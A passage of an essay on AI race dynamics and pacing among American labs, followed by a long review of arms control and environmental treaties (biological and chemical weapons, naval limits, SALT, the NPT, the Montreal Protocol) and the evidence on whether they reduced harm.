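Suppose two American companies, A and B, lead in AI. A is two months ahead of B, and B is five months ahead of the best Chinese lab, so the United States leads by seven months. If A delays its work by more than two months, B takes the lead, and the national lead stays at five months however long A waits. A can therefore use only two of the seven months by itself. The country can use the other five only if A and B slow down together. This assumes that the Chinese lab keeps up its pace, but A would have the same problem with B if China slowed down too.

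So rivalry at home stops any one company from using most of the national lead, even though the lead itself remains. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that the top two teams are usually closer together when more teams compete. At μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, with full information, going from two teams to five cuts the average margin between the top two from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

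American companies may be less hostile to each other than the United States and China are, and lower enmity would let the leader be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement of their model. If we apply their formula to each follower separately, the follower with the smallest ratio of margin to enmity limits how careful the leader can be. In the example, that follower would be B unless its enmity was less than two sevenths of China's. OpenAI's executives might well be that much less hostile to an Anthropic victory than Chinese leaders would be to an American one, but their investors would lose money whichever competitor won.

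Events in autumn 2026 support both sides. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did. He has also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before any run likely to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

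The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He notes that a company does not have to be in the lead to set an example. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks the leader's example is stronger.

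Google's case shows how hard it is for AI companies to slow down together. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, as did Musk and Altman. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that one of its managers had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The releases show that a company can endorse pacing and keep launching products while a competitor waits, though they don't show that Google skipped any tests. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

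The companies could agree among themselves to wait, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. Altman thinks companies can start coordinating without a new law or an exemption from existing competition law. He is probably right about sharing test methods and letting auditors in. An agreement on when to train the next model would be much riskier legally.

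A law that made every American company wait at the same time would solve this problem, because none of them would lose its place to another by obeying. This is the best argument for Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials who could stop a model, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Others think the law would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence.

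The government would also have to want to use the lead to make AI safer. The White House has backed outside evaluators in an accord with the industry, according to Amodei. But Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Congress would probably need his signature to impose one.

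## Treaties and regulations after which the harm continued

Even if Washington slowed its own companies, an international agreement would work only if other countries complied, and many past agreements have disappointed their signatories. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) reviews a century of American arms control and argues that the United States follows treaties strictly while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient.

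She is right about some treaties, but harm that continues after a treaty does not show that the treaty caused the harm, or even that it failed to reduce it. Suppose a weapon kills 1,000 people a year and is spreading so fast that it would soon kill 2,000 a year without a ban. If governments ban it and it then kills 1,200 a year, deaths have risen, but the ban is saving 800 lives a year. Governments often negotiate only once a technology has started to frighten them, when the harm is already growing. A single case is better evidence of how harm continued despite an agreement than of whether the agreement reduced it, and harm has continued in several different ways.

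### Cheating in secret

On November 25, 1969, the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons programme, and then destroyed its stocks. Britain had also given up such weapons and proposed a treaty to ban them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft provided for inspections and banned research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

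At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee had already approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, the opposite of what the treaty required. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. Many of them worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug company, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

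In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), but nobody knows the true number. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 66 deaths, witness estimates of about 105, and accounts that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

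Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. American intelligence analysts did not believe them, partly because satellite images from that spring seemed to show roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak from the laboratory would not prove a violation, because the treaty allows research on defences against disease.

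The dispute lasted until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to President Bush that the laboratory had caused the deaths. Russia let Meselson's team into the city, and he changed his mind after finding that nearly all the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. The accident had not ended the programme. Yeltsin said that the Soviet defence minister had received an order to scrap the site, but that the laboratories moved to another region. The Soviets also set up a new plant in Kazakhstan.

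Foreign governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. The director of one facility defected to Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Leitenberg reports that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied its existence. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia had still not opened its three main military facilities to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

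The treaty did not cause any of this, since the Soviet programme dated from 1928 and its expansion began before anyone had signed. American actions may have contributed a little. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg found no sign in the Soviet documents that this influenced the decision, but the deception was foolish because the United States was about to ask a suspicious rival to disarm.

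The treaty was easy to break because it had no inspectors and because it allowed or banned much of the same work depending on the purpose. As a result, 13 years of argument about Sverdlovsk could not settle whether the Soviets had broken the rules. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Inspections might not have solved the problem. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign a treaty that opened its laboratories, so the alternative may have been no treaty. The United States also came to oppose inspections and in 2001 rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members of the convention and reports that talks on strengthening it ended 2025 in deadlock. The talks resumed in August 2026, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's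 *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists compliance and verification among the issues members still have to settle before a conference in 2027.

### Cheating in the open

Sometimes a treaty left countries free to act openly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them. It created no inspectorate and set no penalties. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that had used it first.

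Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villages in December 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, but they did not cover oil. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas attacks to the League in June 1936, after Italy had won, and the League lifted the sanctions the following month.

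Japan signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was not legally bound when its army used gas in China between 1937 and 1945. Chinese historians count about 2,000 attacks. Iraq, a member since 1931, used gas against Iran from 1983 to 1988, killing or injuring tens of thousands of people. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name. The Council imposed no sanctions, partly because the United States and several other governments did not want Iran to win the war. On March 16, 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people.

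These governments could use gas because nobody was willing to punish them much for it, and because their victims in Ethiopia and Halabja had no gas to retaliate with. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the Protocol did, although the Protocol may have helped by giving their armies a reason not to plan around gas.

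The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, corrected several of these weaknesses. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it has its own inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them.

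The forces of President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons:

- On October 1, 2016, a military helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name and affecting dozens more. EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, summarises the OPCW report that established this.
- In April 2017 the government attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin, the type of weapon it had supposedly given up.
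- On April 7, 2018, at least one helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma. The OPCW (2023) concluded that they killed 43 named people.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026), a monitoring group, has documented 222 chemical attacks in Syria, including some from before the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Syria had also hidden part of its arsenal. When it joined, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). OPCW inspectors noticed gaps in this declaration but could not prove what was missing until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them look. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some were rockets of the type used in Ghouta. The OPCW's director-general said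 in November that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 hidden bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the organisation doubts that anyone will ever draw up a completely accurate list of the weapons.

The inspectors therefore missed some weapons, but the weak response to the violations they did find was a greater problem. Only the Security Council could order sanctions that bound every country, and Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed them in February 2017. Later that year Russia also vetoed the renewal of the team that had been identifying those responsible for the attacks. The United States bombed Syrian targets after Khan Shaykhun and, with Britain and France, after Douma. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a very mild penalty for a government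 fighting to survive. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they restored those rights this July. MIRI's draft AI treaty would give the United States and China a similar veto over inspections.

Even so, Syria's membership may have saved many lives. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly than the nerve agents in the 1,300 tonnes. Every country needs chlorine for ordinary purposes such as cleaning water, so no treaty could have taken it away.

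In November 2026 the British government told the convention's other members that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. The speech, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council, so it can veto sanctions against itself as well as its allies.

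### Building what the text leaves free

A country can also obey a treaty exactly and put its effort into whatever the treaty does not cover. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop an expensive race in battleships. They agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years and capped the total tonnage of each fleet at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

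The treaty also limited cruisers, a smaller and faster type of warship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Most existing cruisers were well below 10,000 tons, and the negotiators chose that figure largely because Britain wanted to keep some new ships that were nearly as big. Every navy then treated the maximum as the standard size, since a smaller cruiser would lose to a rival's largest. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit the number of cruisers, and in February 1929 Congress authorised 15 more for the US Navy. The three largest naval powers did not agree on totals until 1930, in London, when they allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

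The gap in the treaty mattered, but the cruiser race it allowed was smaller than the race the treaty had stopped, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a 35,000-ton battleship and was much less powerful. The signatories could also see exactly where the new race was happening, and it took them eight years to extend the limits to cruisers.

SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, had a more serious gap. One part, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defences. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads. A country could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried three and still comply.

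By official American estimates, the United States increased its strategic warheads from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, while the Soviet Union increased its own from about 2,500 to 5,000. Dodge uses the Soviet increase as evidence that American restraint does not produce restraint in others. But the United States added more warheads than the Soviet Union in those years, so this period is a poor example of American restraint.

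The negotiators limited launchers because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but not its warheads. Also, neither government wanted to give up multiple warheads, because each hoped to gain or keep an advantage in them. The agreement probably saved some money on missile defences and extra launchers. Without it, the two countries might have had more launchers and just as many warheads on each.

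SALT I might also have led to some of the new weapons. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the air force, complained that the Nixon administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American presidents usually need the support of military leaders to get a treaty approved, and that they win it by funding other weapons. Governments also start new programmes to have something to trade away, and then keep them. This is one of the few ways an arms control agreement could itself increase the danger, although nobody can say how many of these weapons the Pentagon would have obtained anyway.

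The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did little to stop the United States or the Soviet Union from developing new warheads, though it was very successful against another harm. In August of that year the two countries and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. After signing, the United States carried out about 700 of its 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500 of its 715, almost all of them underground.

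Radioactive fallout, however, fell sharply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked in 1963 and had dropped by about 95% by 2000. It would have fallen faster if France and China had joined the treaty, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout had caused much of the public anger about testing, so by reducing it the treaty may also have weakened the pressure for a complete ban. The treaty's success depends on whether one thinks its main purpose was to protect people's health or to end the arms race.

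An AI agreement that limited the computing power used in training could have the same problem. Companies could instead run models for longer, combine many of them, or find more efficient methods. MIRI's draft would also restrict research to prevent some of this, but many governments would find that part hardest to accept.

### Leaving a treaty or letting it expire

A country that wants to build more than an agreement allows can often leave it, as Japan did with the naval limits. Many Japanese officers resented the rule that their fleet must be smaller than the American and British ones, and Japan's relations with both countries got much worse after it invaded Manchuria in 1931. On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. In November 1937 it secretly began building the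 *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty had limited battleships to 35,000.

The treaty worked as intended, because Japan announced its departure and the others had two years to prepare. But the notice was useful only to a government that was ready to act on it, and the others prepared slowly. Congress did not approve its largest naval expansion, of about 70%, until July 1940, and most of those ships were still unfinished when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

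Democratic governments also leave agreements. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, whereas the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and it left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. By Perkovich's account, Russia and Iran were complying when it withdrew. Iran began exceeding the nuclear agreement's limits in 2019. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade.

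Dodge argues that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not start the arms race that the treaty's supporters had predicted, since the United States and Russia signed a treaty reducing their strategic forces the same year. This holds for the first few years, but Russia's Poseidon torpedo was partly a response to American defences. Perkovich thinks China is expanding its missile force partly to make sure enough missiles would survive an American attack. Both countries have other reasons to build weapons, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal contributed.

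Perkovich also thinks that cheating can be a symptom of a change in the balance of forces. If the change makes a treaty favour one side, the other will want to cheat or leave, and the parties may have to adjust the limits to save the agreement. His example is the 1987 ban on land-based medium-range missiles. Russia secretly developed and deployed a forbidden missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would probably need adjusting more often than a missile treaty, because the technology changes much faster.

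The 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has also lost members. More than 160 countries had joined it, but Russia, China and the United States had not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines over large areas of the country, several of Russia's neighbours decided that they needed landmines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

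The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, requires only six months' notice to withdraw. If a country is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule is supposed to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it, but it also gives a country that expects an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. A more basic problem was that Russia, the likely invader, had never joined. Finland and the Baltic states were giving up a weapon that Russia kept, and many Americans fear the same situation with China and AI.

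An agreement can also expire without anyone withdrawing. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that Russia refused inspections and stopped sending regular data, while saying that it still respected the warhead limit. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year, but Trump declined. The treaty ended on February 5, 2026.

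The United States and Russia could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). A US State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding to keep to the old limits (quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia*, 2026). Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which is building up its arsenal and has never accepted a limit on it.

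The fixed end date mattered most here because the limits would disappear unless both governments acted, and they had to act while Russia was fighting a war against a country that the United States had armed. Either country could still have withdrawn from a treaty without an end date, but a president would have had to choose to end it. The expiry has not yet harmed anyone directly, and it doesn't show that the treaty failed while it lasted.

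### Harm that outlasts its cause

In other cases, nearly everyone obeys an agreement but the harm continues for decades. Landmines are an example, because a ban does not remove mines already in the ground. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by campaigners for the ban, recorded more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024, most of them civilians. The destruction of the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays, is a clearer example because the rules against it have worked very well.

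Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was getting much thinner every spring, and researchers soon showed that CFCs were the main cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened it several times as evidence of the damage grew. They eventually banned nearly all CFC production, from 1996 in industrial countries and from 2010 in developing ones.

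The ozone hole kept growing after countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In September 2000 it reached almost 30 million square kilometres, larger than North America. Its size was a poor measure of whether the Protocol was working, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. CFC-11, one of the most common, lasts about 50 years on average, and CFC-12 about twice as long. Old refrigerators and foam also still leak CFCs that companies made legally. In 2022, the scientists who advise the Protocol's members expected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 condition until about 2066.

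In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated what would have happened without the Protocol by simulating a world in which the use of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The real ozone layer is recovering slowly, so by this measure the Protocol has been an enormous success, even though some of the harm will last for most of the century.

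Several features made the Montreal Protocol easier to obey than most arms treaties. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join, and rich members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. A two-thirds majority can also speed up cuts for chemicals the Protocol already covers, without waiting for every country to ratify a new agreement. Many of the substitutes warm the climate, however, and in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too.

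AI models that anyone can download may, like CFCs, remain a danger after new releases stop. A government could stop a company from publishing its next model, but it could not recall the copies that people already have. An agreement would then reduce the danger from future models much sooner than from existing ones, and a delay in reaching it would do lasting harm.

The Montreal Protocol has also had a serious case of cheating. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Differences between measurements in the northern and southern hemispheres, and between gases, suggested that somebody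 in eastern Asia was making CFC-11 again.

Two further investigations identified the source of much of the increase. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the gas upwind. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because few other industrial regions had stations that could detect it.

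The Chinese government denied that the problem was as large as the measurements implied, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal factories and tightened its monitoring. Montzka's team found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, from 2018 to 2019, returning to roughly their level of 2008 to 2012. Scientists expected the episode to delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, as long as the illegal production did not resume.

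Independent scientists detected the violation about six years after it began. They could do so because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. The Protocol's own reporting system had missed the violation because it relied on figures that governments supplied about their own industries. The scientists' evidence was much harder to dispute than the rumours from Sverdlovsk. Once China had been embarrassed, it had little reason to protect the factories, since they were small private businesses that made insulation, whereas the Soviet army considered its laboratories important for winning a war.

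## Whether treaties reduced harm overall

To judge a treaty, we need to know what would have happened without it. Scientists could simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol because they understood the chemistry of the ozone layer. Nobody has an equally good model of how governments decide to build weapons, so it is much harder to establish how much harm arms treaties have prevented.

### Countries that never wanted the weapon

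Comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not can be badly misleading, because governments choose whether to join. Researchers call this problem a selection effect. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon and the other 10 want it. The 90 sign a treaty banning it, the 10 refuse, and four of those 10 build it. The treaty has changed nothing, even though 40% of the non-members have the weapon and none of the members do.

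The problem is serious for the most studied arms treaty, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It allows five countries that already had nuclear weapons to keep them while they negotiate about disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. More than 190 countries have signed.

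*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that governments joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for different reasons. Many never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, as South Korea did in 1975. In some countries, a later government may have regretted joining. Iran, for instance, ratified the treaty under the Shah, nine years before the revolution. Researchers cannot reliably tell these countries apart, because a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide its intentions.

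Treaties of a related kind, which ban nuclear weapons from whole regions such as Latin America, provide direct evidence of selection in which countries join. Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* studied all 109 countries that could join one. Countries with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which had more reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. But countries that expected a future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so membership was not limited to countries that faced no threat.

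Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it was. If a powerful country puts the most pressure to join on the governments most likely to build a bomb, the members will include some of the most dangerous cases, which biases a simple comparison with non-members against the treaty.

### Estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. They first estimated each government's general willingness to commit to treaties from its record of joining treaties other than the NPT. They combined this estimate with other characteristics of the country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT. Then they matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and compared their behavior.

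In a given year, the non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for the members. If the estimate is right, membership cut the probability by about 83%.

The weakness is that two governments can have equally good records of signing treaties while only one secretly wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they could not measure everything that matters, but they calculated that a hidden difference of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far.

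Other researchers have reached different answers. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 statistical studies of the question. Six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Some disagreement is to be expected, because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and most kept their programmes secret, so changing the start date of one or two programmes can change the result. With so few cases, a study can easily miss a real effect, so the seven studies are weak evidence that the treaty did nothing.

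CSIS argues that better statistics may never show whether treaties reduced harm overall. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers would have to assign countries to it at random or rerun history without it. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question", meaning that even plentiful, accurate data would not answer it.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons is some evidence that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, nine have them today, although dozens could afford to build them. But Kennedy's forecast may have been too high even without the treaty. Many countries also had less need for a bomb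 because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them.

The case that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced harm is more persuasive because we can see how it might work. Inspections make a secret programme riskier, and companies that run nuclear power stations have a reason to oppose one, because they could lose their foreign suppliers. CSIS reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty and under inspection. North Korea left three years before its first test. But inspectors missed an Iraqi programme that in 1991 may have been less than a year from a test, and governments responded by giving them wider powers.

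Sceptics reply that the treaty has no means of enforcement, and they credit sanctions, threats and bombing with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly argue that the treaty held during the Cold War because the two superpowers colluded to restrain their allies. This matters for AI because MIRI's draft agreement would also have two rivals lead an effort to restrain everyone else. But a treaty and pressure from powerful countries can work together. Inspectors' reports help governments decide whom to pressure, and a country that has promised not to build a bomb finds it harder to justify refusing inspections.

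The NPT therefore probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, although 83% is a much more precise figure than the evidence can support.

### Weapons destroyed

For some treaties, we can at least count the weapons destroyed. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by June 1991 and the United States destroyed 846, with inspectors from each country checking the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

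These totals leave out many weapons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that the INF Treaty covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and bound only two countries. Both could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and could reuse the nuclear charges from the missiles they destroyed. The chemical total excludes whatever members hid, as Syria did, and anything held by Egypt and North Korea, which never joined. In 2018, a year after Russia said it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury.

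We also cannot tell from the totals how many weapons governments would have destroyed anyway. Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, years before the convention existed. But at the time the United States was preparing to make a new type of nerve gas shell, which the convention would have forbidden. In the United States, the convention may have done more to prevent the production of new weapons than to get old ones destroyed.

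### The case against arms control

Dodge thinks the whole practice has made the United States less safe. She works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that favours a stronger nuclear arsenal, and she builds on the work of one of its founders, the strategist Colin Gray. By her account, American officials have believed five false things for most of a century:

- that trade and economic reform will make rivals peaceful
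- that negotiating about weapons improves relations between enemies
- that rivals build weapons because the United States does, and will stop if it stops
- that rivals reason as Americans do and want the same things
- that rivals will keep their promises, or that the United States can make them.

She recalls that the writer Norman Angell argued before the First World War that trade had made aggression too costly to be rational. She thinks American leaders made the same mistake about Russia and China after the Cold War. The US Army shipped its last tanks out of Germany in 2013, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next year.

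Dodge's argument about relations comes mostly from Gray's *House of Cards* (1992). Countries arm because they are hostile, and their hostility also prevents them from agreeing to limits that matter. Once they become friendlier, they can agree easily but no longer need to. Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Dodge points out that the INF Treaty became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. She also cites the 2002 treaty on strategic forces, which Washington and Moscow negotiated quickly. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* also attributes that speed to goodwill on both sides. New START, by contrast, was supposed to help "reset" relations with Russia, but Russia seized Crimea three years after the treaty took effect.

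Dodge's best evidence that rivals reason differently comes from a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only drive both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin answered that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones immoral. Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, but by the late 1980s it had about four times as many strategic warheads. In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviets, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet arms control official, later said the American push for the treaty had been a "pleasant surprise" because it freed money for missiles.

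Dodge argues that democracies respond slowly to cheating because the leaders who signed a treaty do not want to tell voters that it has failed. American intelligence found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The US government took two years to call it a violation, and Moscow took another four to admit it. She credits the admission to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure. Meanwhile, the complying country loses the ability to respond. Its armed forces stop planning for weapons they are not allowed to have, and Congress stops paying for research on them.

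Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties, given how it has usually handled them. If it negotiates one anyway, she wants a "red team" to challenge the negotiators' assumptions, and she wants the government to tell Congress, before the treaty is approved, how it would punish each likely violation.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Maurer offers a partial answer, because he thinks people judge treaties by different standards without noticing. He distinguishes three purposes, each of which rests on a theory of why wars happen:

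- **Disarmament** means reducing the number of weapons and the influence of the people who profit from them. Its supporters think arms makers and military institutions push countries into war.
- **Stability** means limiting the weapons that make it tempting to strike first. Its supporters think certain weapons cause wars, as in Jervis's account of the security dilemma.
- **Advantage** means limiting a dangerous rival more than oneself. Its supporters think aggressive governments cause wars, and that peaceful ones prevent them by being stronger.

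Each purpose has critics, who argue that disarmament could weaken deterrence, that stability depends on being able to tell dangerous weapons from safe ones, and that seeking advantage gives the rival little reason to sign. Historians cannot settle which purpose is best because they still disagree about which theory of war is right. Maurer thinks governments have usually succeeded by pursuing several purposes at once. For instance, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited fortified bases as well as battleships to make attacks across the Pacific harder, and it kept Japan's fleet smaller than the British and American ones.

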